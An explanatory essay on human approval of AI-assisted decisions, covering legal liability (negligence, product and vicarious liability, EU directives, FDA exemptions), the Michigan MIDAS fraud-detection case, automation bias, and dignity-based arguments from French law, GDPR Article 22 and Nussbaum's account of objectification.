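# Human approval of AI-assisted decisions as a source of legal responsibility and a protection of dignity

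## What a human approval step is and what it can be for

A human approval step is a point in a process where a decision proposed by an AI system takes effect only if a person accepts it. For example, a radiologist signs a report that an image-analysis tool drafted, or a caseworker confirms that a claimant's benefit should stop. The approver is the person who accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer that built it.

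Lawmakers often require human involvement in automated decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law-review article on such rules, reports that more than forty United States government policies demand human oversight or involvement. The usual reason is that the person will catch mistakes. But an approver can also be there to give the law someone to hold liable, or to show respect to the person whose money or liberty is at stake. Rule-makers rarely state which of these purposes they have in mind.

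### Approval, monitoring and appeal

A person who approves AI-assisted decisions is one kind of "human in the loop," a common phrase with a broad meaning. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone involved in an individual decision made with an algorithm. This includes a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, and also a clerk who approves everything, because the definition does not require the person to be good at the job.

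Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by what it causes. They call an approval requirement a "gate" because no decision results without the person's act. Monitoring is a "switch" because the system produces decisions by default, and the person watching can stop or change them. They place the boundary between the two at levels five and six of an older scale of automation from engineering psychology. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The levels are adjacent on the scale, but if the person goes home early, proposals at level five wait while those at level six all go through. Baum and Laux add that a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become.

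Approval differs from later review in its timing. Someone who reads the system's logs once a week can change how it treats future cases but does not change past decisions. An appeal reopens a past decision, usually because the affected person has complained, and often with new evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns such tasks to separate layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer enforces the regulations. Approval belongs to the layer that works in real time.

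Gaube and colleagues judge oversight only by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a signature that never changes an outcome has no value. Baum and Laux are nearly as strict. They argue that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging, is not an overseer. Both papers treat human involvement chiefly as a control on risk. The claim that approval has other uses rests on ideas from law and ethics.

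### Liability, accountability and moral responsibility

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. Three forms of it matter for approval steps, though the details differ between countries:

- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, where that failure harms someone to whom the person owed such care.
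- Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness.
- Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for a wrong that another party, typically an employee, commits in the course of the work.

Accountability is wider than legal responsibility. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a manager or a parliamentary committee. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Punishment alone does not meet this definition. An approver who cannot explain why the system proposed a decision can still lose her job over it, but the forum will have learned nothing about why the decision went wrong.

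Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. On most accounts, it depends on whether the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing, and whether she had real control over it.

Legal liability, accountability and moral responsibility can fall on different people or institutions in a single case. Suppose a caseworker spends four minutes on a file that lacks the claimant's latest letter, then wrongly approves stopping the claimant's benefits. A court might order the agency to pay, and her manager might demand an explanation from her, while a fair observer would mostly blame whoever set the pace of work. Crootof and colleagues group the three together when they describe the accountability role in terms of someone who is "legally liable, morally responsible, or otherwise accountable". A rule that secures one of them may leave the others unsettled.

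### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a rule-maker might want a person in the loop. They call the list illustrative, and one person can fill several roles at once. The examples in the table are adapted from theirs.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general prediction to the individual case, or counter bias | A physician overrides a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
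| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official tells a prisoner why the board refused parole |
| Dignitary | Ensure that the process treats the affected person as a person and not as an object | A judge, and not a program, passes sentence |
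| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A physician with the final say over a treatment answers for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks | An agency points to its reviewing officer when critics ask about automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader must approve each order that a high-speed trading program generates |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck because the union insists |
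| Interface | Connect users with the system | A customer-service agent enters a caller's details and puts the output into plain words |

The accountability role has a cynical version, in which the person is there to take the blame for people with more control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A stated purpose can also conceal another one. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs find it easy to argue that only they can catch the machine's errors.

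Only the corrective role aims directly at better decisions in ordinary cases. A regulator, they write, may want a human "without regard to (or even with the intention of undermining) performance", because other values come first. Their example is criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than judges do, which they call an immense "if", the value of having a human give reasons and treat the defendant as a person might still justify keeping the judge at the centre.

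They acknowledge that human approval can make decisions less accurate. They consider it debatable to give up accuracy for the sake of dignity, and probably a mistake to give it up so that someone can be held liable. The loss of accuracy can also harm the people whom the human is supposed to protect. A less accurate sentencing process keeps some defendants in prison who could safely have gone home, and those defendants may not regard the judge's attention as fair compensation.

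The approver's role also determines what she needs. To correct errors, she needs the power to change the result. To justify a decision, she needs to understand how the system reached it, but she does not necessarily need any power over it. If her only role is to absorb liability, she only needs to be present.

### What error correction achieved in Michigan

Error reduction is the easiest purpose to measure, and Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to detect benefit fraud. The agency wanted the system because it was short of money. State unemployment peaked at 15.3% in the Great Recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (University of Michigan, 2024).

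MIDAS flagged claimants and sent automatic questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them no longer checked. It then charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Penalties reached 400 percent, according to the Associated Press (2017).

When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its past fraud findings, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 that its computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The agency announced these results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Crootof and colleagues report a wider gap, saying that an audit found 93% of the fully automated findings wrong, against 44% where a human had reviewed the case. Their 93% is not directly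 comparable with the 44% because it comes from a first, partial review in 2016, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

Even that gap does not measure what the investigators contributed, because cases were not assigned to the two groups at random and the referred ones may have been stronger to begin with. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong, since the agency said that most reversals involved overpayments without intent to defraud.

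The 44% matters as much as the gap, since people had worked on those cases and nearly half the accusations were still reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim count, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), provides part of the explanation. It covers 14,454 cases with what the agency calls "some level of staff involvement", which may have been less than a full approval step. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and taken the average to show that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. An investigator who followed this practice had no reason to disagree with the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it. The benefit of a human is easier to see in another 15% of the reversals, where the reviewers had reached the claimant and learned something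 new.

Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a later state law requires a person to verify a case before the agency treats it as fraud.

### Automation bias

Approvers can also miss errors that are plainly visible. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.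 The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic, but they show that experience only partly protects against automation bias.

People also reject AI advice that is correct. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public, both groups did this more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by an AI system, participants who disliked AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also wrongly changed more correct labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their choices. If so, the corrective and accountability roles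 are connected, because an approver who expects to explain her decision may check more carefully.

### An invented example: 400 payment stops a day

The following case and its figures are invented to make the arguments concrete. A benefits agency uses a model that proposes 400 payment stops a day, and a caseworker must approve each stop before it takes effect. Four caseworkers each handle 100 proposals in a seven-hour day, which gives them 4.2 minutes a case. Twenty of the 400 proposals are wrong. The caseworkers catch four of these and add no errors of their own, so 16 wrong stops remain and the error rate falls from 5% to 4%.

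The assumption that reviewers add no errors is optimistic. If they also rejected four of the 380 sound proposals, about one in a hundred, the error rate would return to 5%. Even if they add none, the improvement takes a lot of staff time, at 28 hours for four corrections, or one full working day for each.

The other 396 signatures are partly a by-product of the search for errors, because the caseworkers could not know in advance which four cases to open. But even if they caught all twenty errors, they would still sign 380 stops that would have gone ahead in the same form without them. If those signatures have a value of their own, it must come from something a signature can do without changing the decision, such as settling who is legally responsible for the stopped payment, or assuring the claimant that a person considered her case before the money stopped.

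## The case for approval as a way to fix legal responsibility

The argument for approval as a source of legal responsibility begins with machines that learn. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) observed that societies usually divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as its manual describes, because the manual lets her predict and so control its behaviour. The manufacturer is responsible when the machine departs from the manual. This division is based on the familiar principle that responsibility requires knowledge and control.

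A machine that keeps learning after delivery can fall outside this division. Matthias gives the example of an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn, and nobody in the building told it to skip the 34th floor. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person had enough control to deserve the blame.

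In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may not be to blame, because they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and because a system that makes its own choices will make some that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander accepted a risk when he sent it out, as an officer does when he orders artillery fire, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for what it attacks. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must accept responsibility for each killing, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did so and why.

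Both philosophers considered putting a human expert in charge of the final decision. Matthias noted in a footnote that an expert could verify each diagnosis made by a lung cancer system and take responsibility for it, but the system was intended for places that had no expert. Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He expected armies to abandon it eventually, because people decide too slowly for air combat and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. These practical objections have less force in a hospital that employs radiologists or an agency that employs caseworkers.

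Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can already determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. The legal case for approval can hold even if either argument is right. Even if someone among the designers, managers and suppliers is always responsible, an injured person still has to find out who it is and prove it, which is easier when an approver has been named in advance.

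### What a named approver adds

A professional who approves a decision about a patient owes that patient a duty of care, which a program does not. The professional may also hold a licence that can be revoked. Crootof and colleagues point out that only certain professionals may write medical prescriptions, so a system that recommends drugs needs a human to prescribe them. Lawmakers did not write that rule with AI in mind, but it makes a licensed person responsible for every prescription.

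Approval can also produce a record of reasons, if the deployer requires one. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts may infer negligence when a clinician departs from established guidance without explaining why. They may also draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information within its control. A hospital that kept no record of what its system proposed, or why the physician accepted it, could therefore weaken its own defence.

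Finally, a court or a manager can question an approver, as accountability requires. Developers can explain how a model works in general, but they usually know nothing about the particular claimant. The caseworker at least had the claimant's file open when she approved the decision. But if she signs 100 files a day, she is unlikely to remember one of them six months later, so her answers will depend on her notes.

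Some professionals already accept this role. In focus groups held by the law professor Sara Gerke and her team, 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union generally agreed that they keep final responsibility when they use AI (Medical Economics, 2025). The group was small, and the surgeons were speaking in a discussion, where it is easier to accept responsibility than in a lawsuit.

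### When it is fair to hold the approver responsible

Crootof and colleagues say that responsibility can legitimately fall on the human if she has enough power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. In the invented benefits agency, each caseworker has the power to reject a payment stop. Her information depends on whether the claimant's letters reach her screen, and her judgment depends on her training. She has 4.2 minutes, which may be enough to notice that the system has confused two people with the same name, but not to phone a former employer and wait for someone to look up the dates.

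Her employer controls most of these conditions. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast and accurate decision-support system, reduces its physicians to checking the output, and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most of the physicians would probably accept whatever the system suggested. A duty to oversee the system still implicitly makes them responsible, and Giorgetti and colleagues warn that their share of the liability could exceed their real part in the decision. Critics call a person in this position a liability sink.

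*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets a more demanding standard. It builds on the theory of the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends this theory from a single mind to a system of people and machines, with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

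Tracking requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons, so that different reasons would have led to different behaviour. Their example is a military system that detects whether children are present at a target. It must report their presence or absence correctly, and what it then does must reflect the moral reasons of the people who use it. It must be reliable enough for its purpose, though it need not be infallible. An agency could test decisions to stop payments in a similar way, by adding a letter that explains a claimant's missing income to the file and seeing whether the decision changes.

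Tracing requires somebody to understand what the system is doing and what is morally at stake. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, summarises this as a requirement that the system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with the system. That person could be the approver, but could also be an engineer or a manager. Tracing therefore supports an approval step only if the approver has this understanding, which signing does not give her.

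An approver may not need to understand every step of the system's reasoning to be responsible for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the result, because she knowingly chose a random method. An approver who knowingly relies on an imperfect model is in a similar position. But a coin's odds are well known, and if a caseworker's agency has not told her the model's error rate, she cannot knowingly accept the risk.

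The degree of control the law requires also varies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A signature approving a decision might therefore be enough to support a claim for compensation but far too little for a conviction.

Sparrow identified a problem that extra time does not solve. He described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but she relies on the display to identify the target, and Sparrow doubted that she could answer for the consequences if it was wrong. The problem is worst when the approver can see the facts only through the system that made the proposal. The case for holding a radiologist responsible is stronger when she can look at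 the original scan.

### How approval changes a lawsuit

Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour and the patient sues. If no clinician looked at the scan, an obvious defendant is the company that made the tool, and the patient may have to show that the tool was defective. She would need evidence about how the company trained and tested the software, and the company holds most of that evidence. The law professor Michelle Mello, whose advice to hospitals appears in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), thinks a poor but opaque tool may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand. Lawyers find it hard to prove that the opaque tool caused the harm.

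If a radiologist approved the report, the patient can claim that the radiologist was negligent. The dispute is then whether a competent radiologist would have accepted the report after looking at the same scan, which other radiologists can testify about without knowing how the software works. Crootof and colleagues think a physician who follows a wrong AI diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though they call the law uncertain. Mello similarly expects that tools with a person in the loop may bring more liability for hospitals and clinicians. Supporters of the accountability role want this because courts have long experience of deciding such claims, though hospital lawyers will take it as a warning.

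Vicarious liability can extend the claim to the hospital that employs the radiologist, which usually has more money than she does and more control over her workload. The doctrine requires wrongdoing by an employee, so it is hard to apply to software. Berz notes that AI systems are proprietary tools designed and controlled by distant companies, not employees. When an employee must approve the system's output, the hospital can be liable for that employee's wrongdoing.

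The agency is not vicariously liable, however, if the caseworker did nothing wrong, and a caseworker who does everything a reasonable person could do in 4.2 minutes has not been negligent. The claimant would then have to argue that the agency itself was careless in how it organised the work. The claimant could have made much the same argument if the agency had employed no approver.

Suing the approver does not necessarily release the developer from liability. Giorgetti and colleagues note that a court can find several parties liable in one malpractice case and divide the liability between them. Contracts may also divide it in advance. Mello advises hospitals to negotiate licences under which developers bear a fair share of liability, and to watch for disclaimers that shift it to the user. The clinician who will sign the reports may have no say in those negotiations.

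Approval can also weaken a legal claim. Courts in the United States have invalidated some algorithmic government decisions because the procedure was inadequate, and Crootof and colleagues observe that including a human undermines challenges on that ground. A claimant who could have challenged the whole automated procedure may then have to show what was wrong with one official's decision.

### When a physician is liable for following or rejecting AI advice

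In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) analyzed how existing negligence law would apply to American physicians who use AI. They considered eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI system recommends standard care, whether its advice is correct, and whether the physician follows it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a physician is liable only if she departs from the standard of care and an injury results. The table applies that rule to each scenario.

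| AI recommends | Advice is | Physician | Patient injured? | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Correct | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Correct | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Incorrect | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | Incorrect | Rejects | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Correct | Follows | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Correct | Rejects | Yes | No |
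| Non-standard care | Incorrect | Follows | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Incorrect | Rejects | No | No |

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the system recommends 40 for a patient. If the physician gives 40 and the patient suffers an overdose, she is liable. If she gives 10 and the patient dies because he needed 40, she is not liable, because she followed accepted practice. Rejecting non-standard advice never makes her liable, however good the advice was. Price and colleagues therefore thought that physicians were safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and regretted that this gave them a reason to forgo its benefits. In this case, the accountability role of approval conflicts with its corrective role.

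The patient is injured in four of the eight scenarios, and the physician is liable in only two of those four. Every injured patient therefore has an approver to question, but the approver does not always owe compensation. The scenarios are not equally common, so the table does not show what proportion of injured patients would win. A defender of approval can fairly reply that negligence law protected physicians who followed standard care long before AI, and that the patients who lose in these scenarios would also have lost then.

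### How the standard of care may change

The table depends on what counts as standard care, which changes as medicine does. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. In the drug example, the physician who gave 40 milligrams would gain some protection before the physician who gave 10 became vulnerable to liability, if that happened at all.

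Other scholars go further and argue that malpractice law will require physicians in some fields to use machines that are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz disagrees. In her view, a clinician's duty depends on what a reasonable person in the clinician's position could understand and act on, and a tool's better average score is not enough to establish that duty. She argues that a duty to use or follow AI arises only when an institution has endorsed the tool and clinicians have enough information about it, before they adopt it and when they interpret a particular output. Part of the burden of justifying its use would then move from the clinician to whoever designed and approved the tool.

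Berz builds on two English cases. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint, and he was severely injured. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. Together the cases suggest that a hospital could defend hurried approvals by showing that other hospitals also give their radiologists very little time per scan, but a judge could still find the common practice indefensible.

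Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on liability for medical AI when they wrote, and Berz still reasons largely from older negligence cases. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to a human in the loop, and Gerke said in 2025 that physicians and hospitals bear the burden under current law. Researchers have begun to use mock juries to study whether jurors would agree.

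### How a clinician's review can exempt a tool from regulation

In American medicine, having a human decision-maker can also affect whether a tool needs a regulator's permission. Software that counts as a medical device must generally go through the Food and Drug Administration before its developer can market it, which takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports a health professional's decisions. To qualify, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the radiologist's tool would not qualify.

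Developers design products with this rule in mind. Crootof and colleagues describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, an alert system at Duke University, worked with regulatory officials to make sure it counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. The FDA interprets the exemption in guidance that it has revised since 2016, and legal scholars have found it unclear how the exemption applies to machine learning. A clinician can trace a recommendation to its basis much more easily when it comes from a simple rule than when it comes from a model whose outputs even its developers cannot explain.

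The exemption makes sense if a clinician's review can replace some of a regulator's, and its condition matches one requirement for fair responsibility, that the approver have the information she needs. But Crootof and colleagues point out that the exemption depends on what the developer intends, and does not require anyone to carry out the review or hospitals to allow time for it. A tool could therefore reach patients without FDA scrutiny because clinicians are expected to check its output, even if they are too busy to do so.

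Legal responsibility can also be fixed without a human approver. IDx-DR, for example, makes diagnoses without a clinician's involvement and is therefore covered by medical malpractice insurance. That insurance is available to a patient it misdiagnoses even if no physician was negligent.

### Liability for AI in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not directly settle who pays when one causes harm. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove their claims. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has announced no successor.

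The directive might have done little for people harmed by an approved decision. Berz notes that, according to its preamble, a claim against a clinician who acted on AI advice is no more difficult than an ordinary negligence claim. She thinks this overlooked that a clinician may be unable to detect a spurious correlation in a model or question how it reached its result. The drafters had in effect assumed that having a human decision-maker removes the difficulties AI creates for negligence claims.

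A new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Bauer explains that it introduces duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, in some circumstances. Courts can do this, for example, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool should therefore find it easier to sue the manufacturer, and will depend less on proving that a particular clinician was careless.

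The benefits claimant would gain much less. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a stopped payment on its own is none of these. If she wants compensation, she must still seek it from the agency and the caseworker who approved the stop.

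## The case for approval as a protection of dignity

If an agency is correct to stop a claimant's benefits, she has no loss that a court would compensate, so liability rules do little for her. The dignity argument for human approval still applies to her, because it holds that the agency owes her a person's attention before it stops the payments, even if the outcome would be the same without it. The best-known legal version of this idea is a European right that began in a French statute.

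### The French law of 1978

Early in 1974 the French press attacked SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister forbade departments to connect any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's liberty. It noted that people could hardly discover or contest what a computer held about them, but that the same was true of many paper files. It recommended acting anyway, because safeguards would take time to work and the files were growing fast. One section of its report concerns the ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

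The government's 1976 bill went beyond privacy. According to Celeste and De Gregorio's *Digital Humanism*, it barred courts and administrative bodies from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing, and let people challenge the data and logic behind automated results. In a 1977 bill by Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*, the French Communist Party proposed extending this right of challenge to manual processing. A parliamentary law committee then made the ban on solely automated assessment stricter for courts. It wanted to keep the judicial decision "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and thought that people should not escape the responsibility of judging one another.

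The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the final text, which became law in January 1978. Article 2 bars courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing that defines that person's profile or personality. Administrative bodies and private companies may use such processing, but not as the only basis for such a decision.

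French law still has a separate and stricter rule for courts than for administrative bodies. An approval step can satisfy the administrative rule, because the approver's own judgment can supply another basis for the decision. But a judge who relied on an automated personality profile would break the law even after studying it carefully. The committee's reason for this did not depend on accuracy either, since it accepted that judges make mistakes.

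### From Article 15 to Article 22

Portugal and Spain adopted similar rules in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the European Union's Data Protection Directive required all member states to do so. Article 15 of the directive gave every person a right not to be subject to a decision that affected her legally or significantly and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as her creditworthiness or performance at work.

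*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes two reasons the European Commission gave while drafting the directive. In 1990 the Commission wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. They lose influence over those decisions when a powerful institution decides solely on their "data shadow", the picture their records give of them. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibilities. The Commission accepted automatic approval of loans but suggested that a lender delay a refusal until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

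The reason given in 1992 is a problem for anyone who relies on an approval step, because it describes automation bias, which affects approvers themselves. Bygrave therefore reads "solely" to cover a decision that a person formally made but nobody actively assessed. Courts and regulators have since had to work out how much assessment is enough.

Neither reason mentions dignity. Bygrave reads it into them, and argues that the insult of "being judged by a machine" might be a significant effect by itself. The exceptions to Article 15 fit that reading badly. They let an employer hire someone based only on a psychometric test, even if she found it demeaning, because the employer had granted her request for a contract. If being judged by a machine were the wrong, getting the job would not undo it. Article 15 was also weak in practice. Bygrave compares it to a house of cards because the right failed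 if any one of its conditions was missing. A person who invoked it successfully could make the organisation review its criteria but not change them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive in May 2018. In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave argue that Article 22 is stronger on its face, though they have doubts about it. It allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

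Celeste and De Gregorio observe that Article 22 does not mention the values behind it, and they propose dignity. They connect dignity with the constitutions that European countries wrote after Nazi camps had reduced people to serial numbers. The first article of Germany's 1949 Basic Law declares dignity inviolable. The German constitutional court relied on that article in 1983, when it warned that automated files could be combined into a personality profile whose accuracy the person could not adequately control.

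Celeste and De Gregorio also argue that human beings are too complex and unpredictable for any machine to understand fully. Even if a machine one day understood 99.9% of human nature, they write, Article 22 would exist to protect the other 0.1%. But a caseworker with 4.2 minutes and a file understands far less than 99.9% of a claimant, so if she protects the claimant's dignity, complete understanding cannot be the reason.

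### What is wrong with judging a data shadow

Bygrave worries that data images may "usurp the constitutive authority of the physical self". A person normally has some say in who she is. She can explain what she did, or act differently tomorrow. When an institution acts only on her records, they determine who she is to that institution, even though they are incomplete and often misleading.

Suppose a claimant applied for no jobs for three weeks because she was nursing her father. The agency's records show that she stopped looking for work, but a count of her applications over three months would have shown a diligent job-seeker. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, makes the general point that any computation of a person from her data could have been done differently and produced a different picture of her. She argues for a right to reject such a computation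 or have it done another way.

So far this could be a complaint about accuracy. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Objectification* (1995) helps to explain what might be wrong even when the decision is correct. She distinguished seven ways of treating a person as a thing:

- using her as a tool for one's own purposes
- denying her autonomy
- treating her as inert, as if she could not act
- treating her as interchangeable with others
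- treating her as something one may damage or break into
- treating her as property
- ignoring her feelings and experience.

Several of these fit an automatic payment stop, though ownership does not. The agency treats the claimant as inert if it gives her no chance to respond, and as interchangeable if it stops her payments because people with similar records were ineligible. It ignores her experience if the process has no way to account for the fact that she will miss her rent.

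Nussbaum thought that whether such treatment is wrong depends largely on context. A bus company that counts passengers, for example, treats them as interchangeable but harms nobody. Her account therefore allows some uses of statistics about people, but it supports a complaint against an institution that takes away someone's income without ever dealing with her as a person who can act, speak and suffer.

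### Whether a human decision is respectful in itself

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak claim about how a human in the loop could help. The strong claim is that a human decision-maker makes the process less objectifying simply by being human. The weak claim is that she makes it less objectifying through what she does for the affected person, such as listening or giving reasons.

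Taken literally, the strong claim requires only that the approver be human and make the decision. She need not meet the claimant, explain anything or improve the result. The caseworker in the invented agency satisfies this requirement 100 times a day. Yet she never meets a claimant and sees only the data shadow that the model used, and it is hard to see how viewing it for a few minutes could help her see the claimant as a person.

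A defender of approval could also require the caseworker to keep in mind that the file concerns someone's rent and food, and to accept the decision as her own. That would exclude habitual clicking. But the agency's log and the claimant's letter would be the same whether or not she did this, so neither the deployer nor the claimant could show whether the standard had been met.

The law professor Tal Zarsky rejects the strong claim. In *Transparent Predictions* (2013), he calls it "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic", according to Crootof and colleagues. He would protect dignity by assuring people that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. People once found it insulting to reach an answering machine, and most no longer do. Bygrave's account leaves room for this objection, because he thinks feeling insulted counts in law only if a considerable number of other people find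 the reaction reasonable. Fewer people may find it reasonable as automated decisions become familiar.

The reply to Zarsky is that people can show real respect through a convention while it lasts. An unsigned printed condolence card offends people, even though the signature matters only by custom. If most people still expect a person to decide whether they keep their income, an agency that ignores this expectation slights them. But this defence holds only where and while people have that expectation, and some claimants may already prefer a machine. Someone whose eligibility depends on a humiliating illness, for example, may not want four caseworkers to read about it.

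Human bureaucracies also objectify people. The French commission found that people could not contest many paper files, and the Michigan investigators who averaged claimants' wages over a quarter treated them as interchangeable without a computer. Defenders of human decisions answer that a clerk can notice when a rule does not fit the person in front of her, and can feel ashamed of applying it. Whether this protects anyone depends on the clerk's working conditions. If the agency disciplines caseworkers who fall behind, shame will mostly make them unhappy without changing their decisions.

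### Judgment by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds that do not depend on kindness or skill. They begin by conceding that machines will probably become better than people at reaching correct results, which would make any defense of human judgment based on its results temporary.

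Their alternative starts from democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the judged could in some meaningful sense change places, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who may one day be a defendant can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and her verdict is then a case of citizens governing themselves. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a machine that cannot stand trial or go to prison cannot change places with the people it judges, however well it imitates sympathy.

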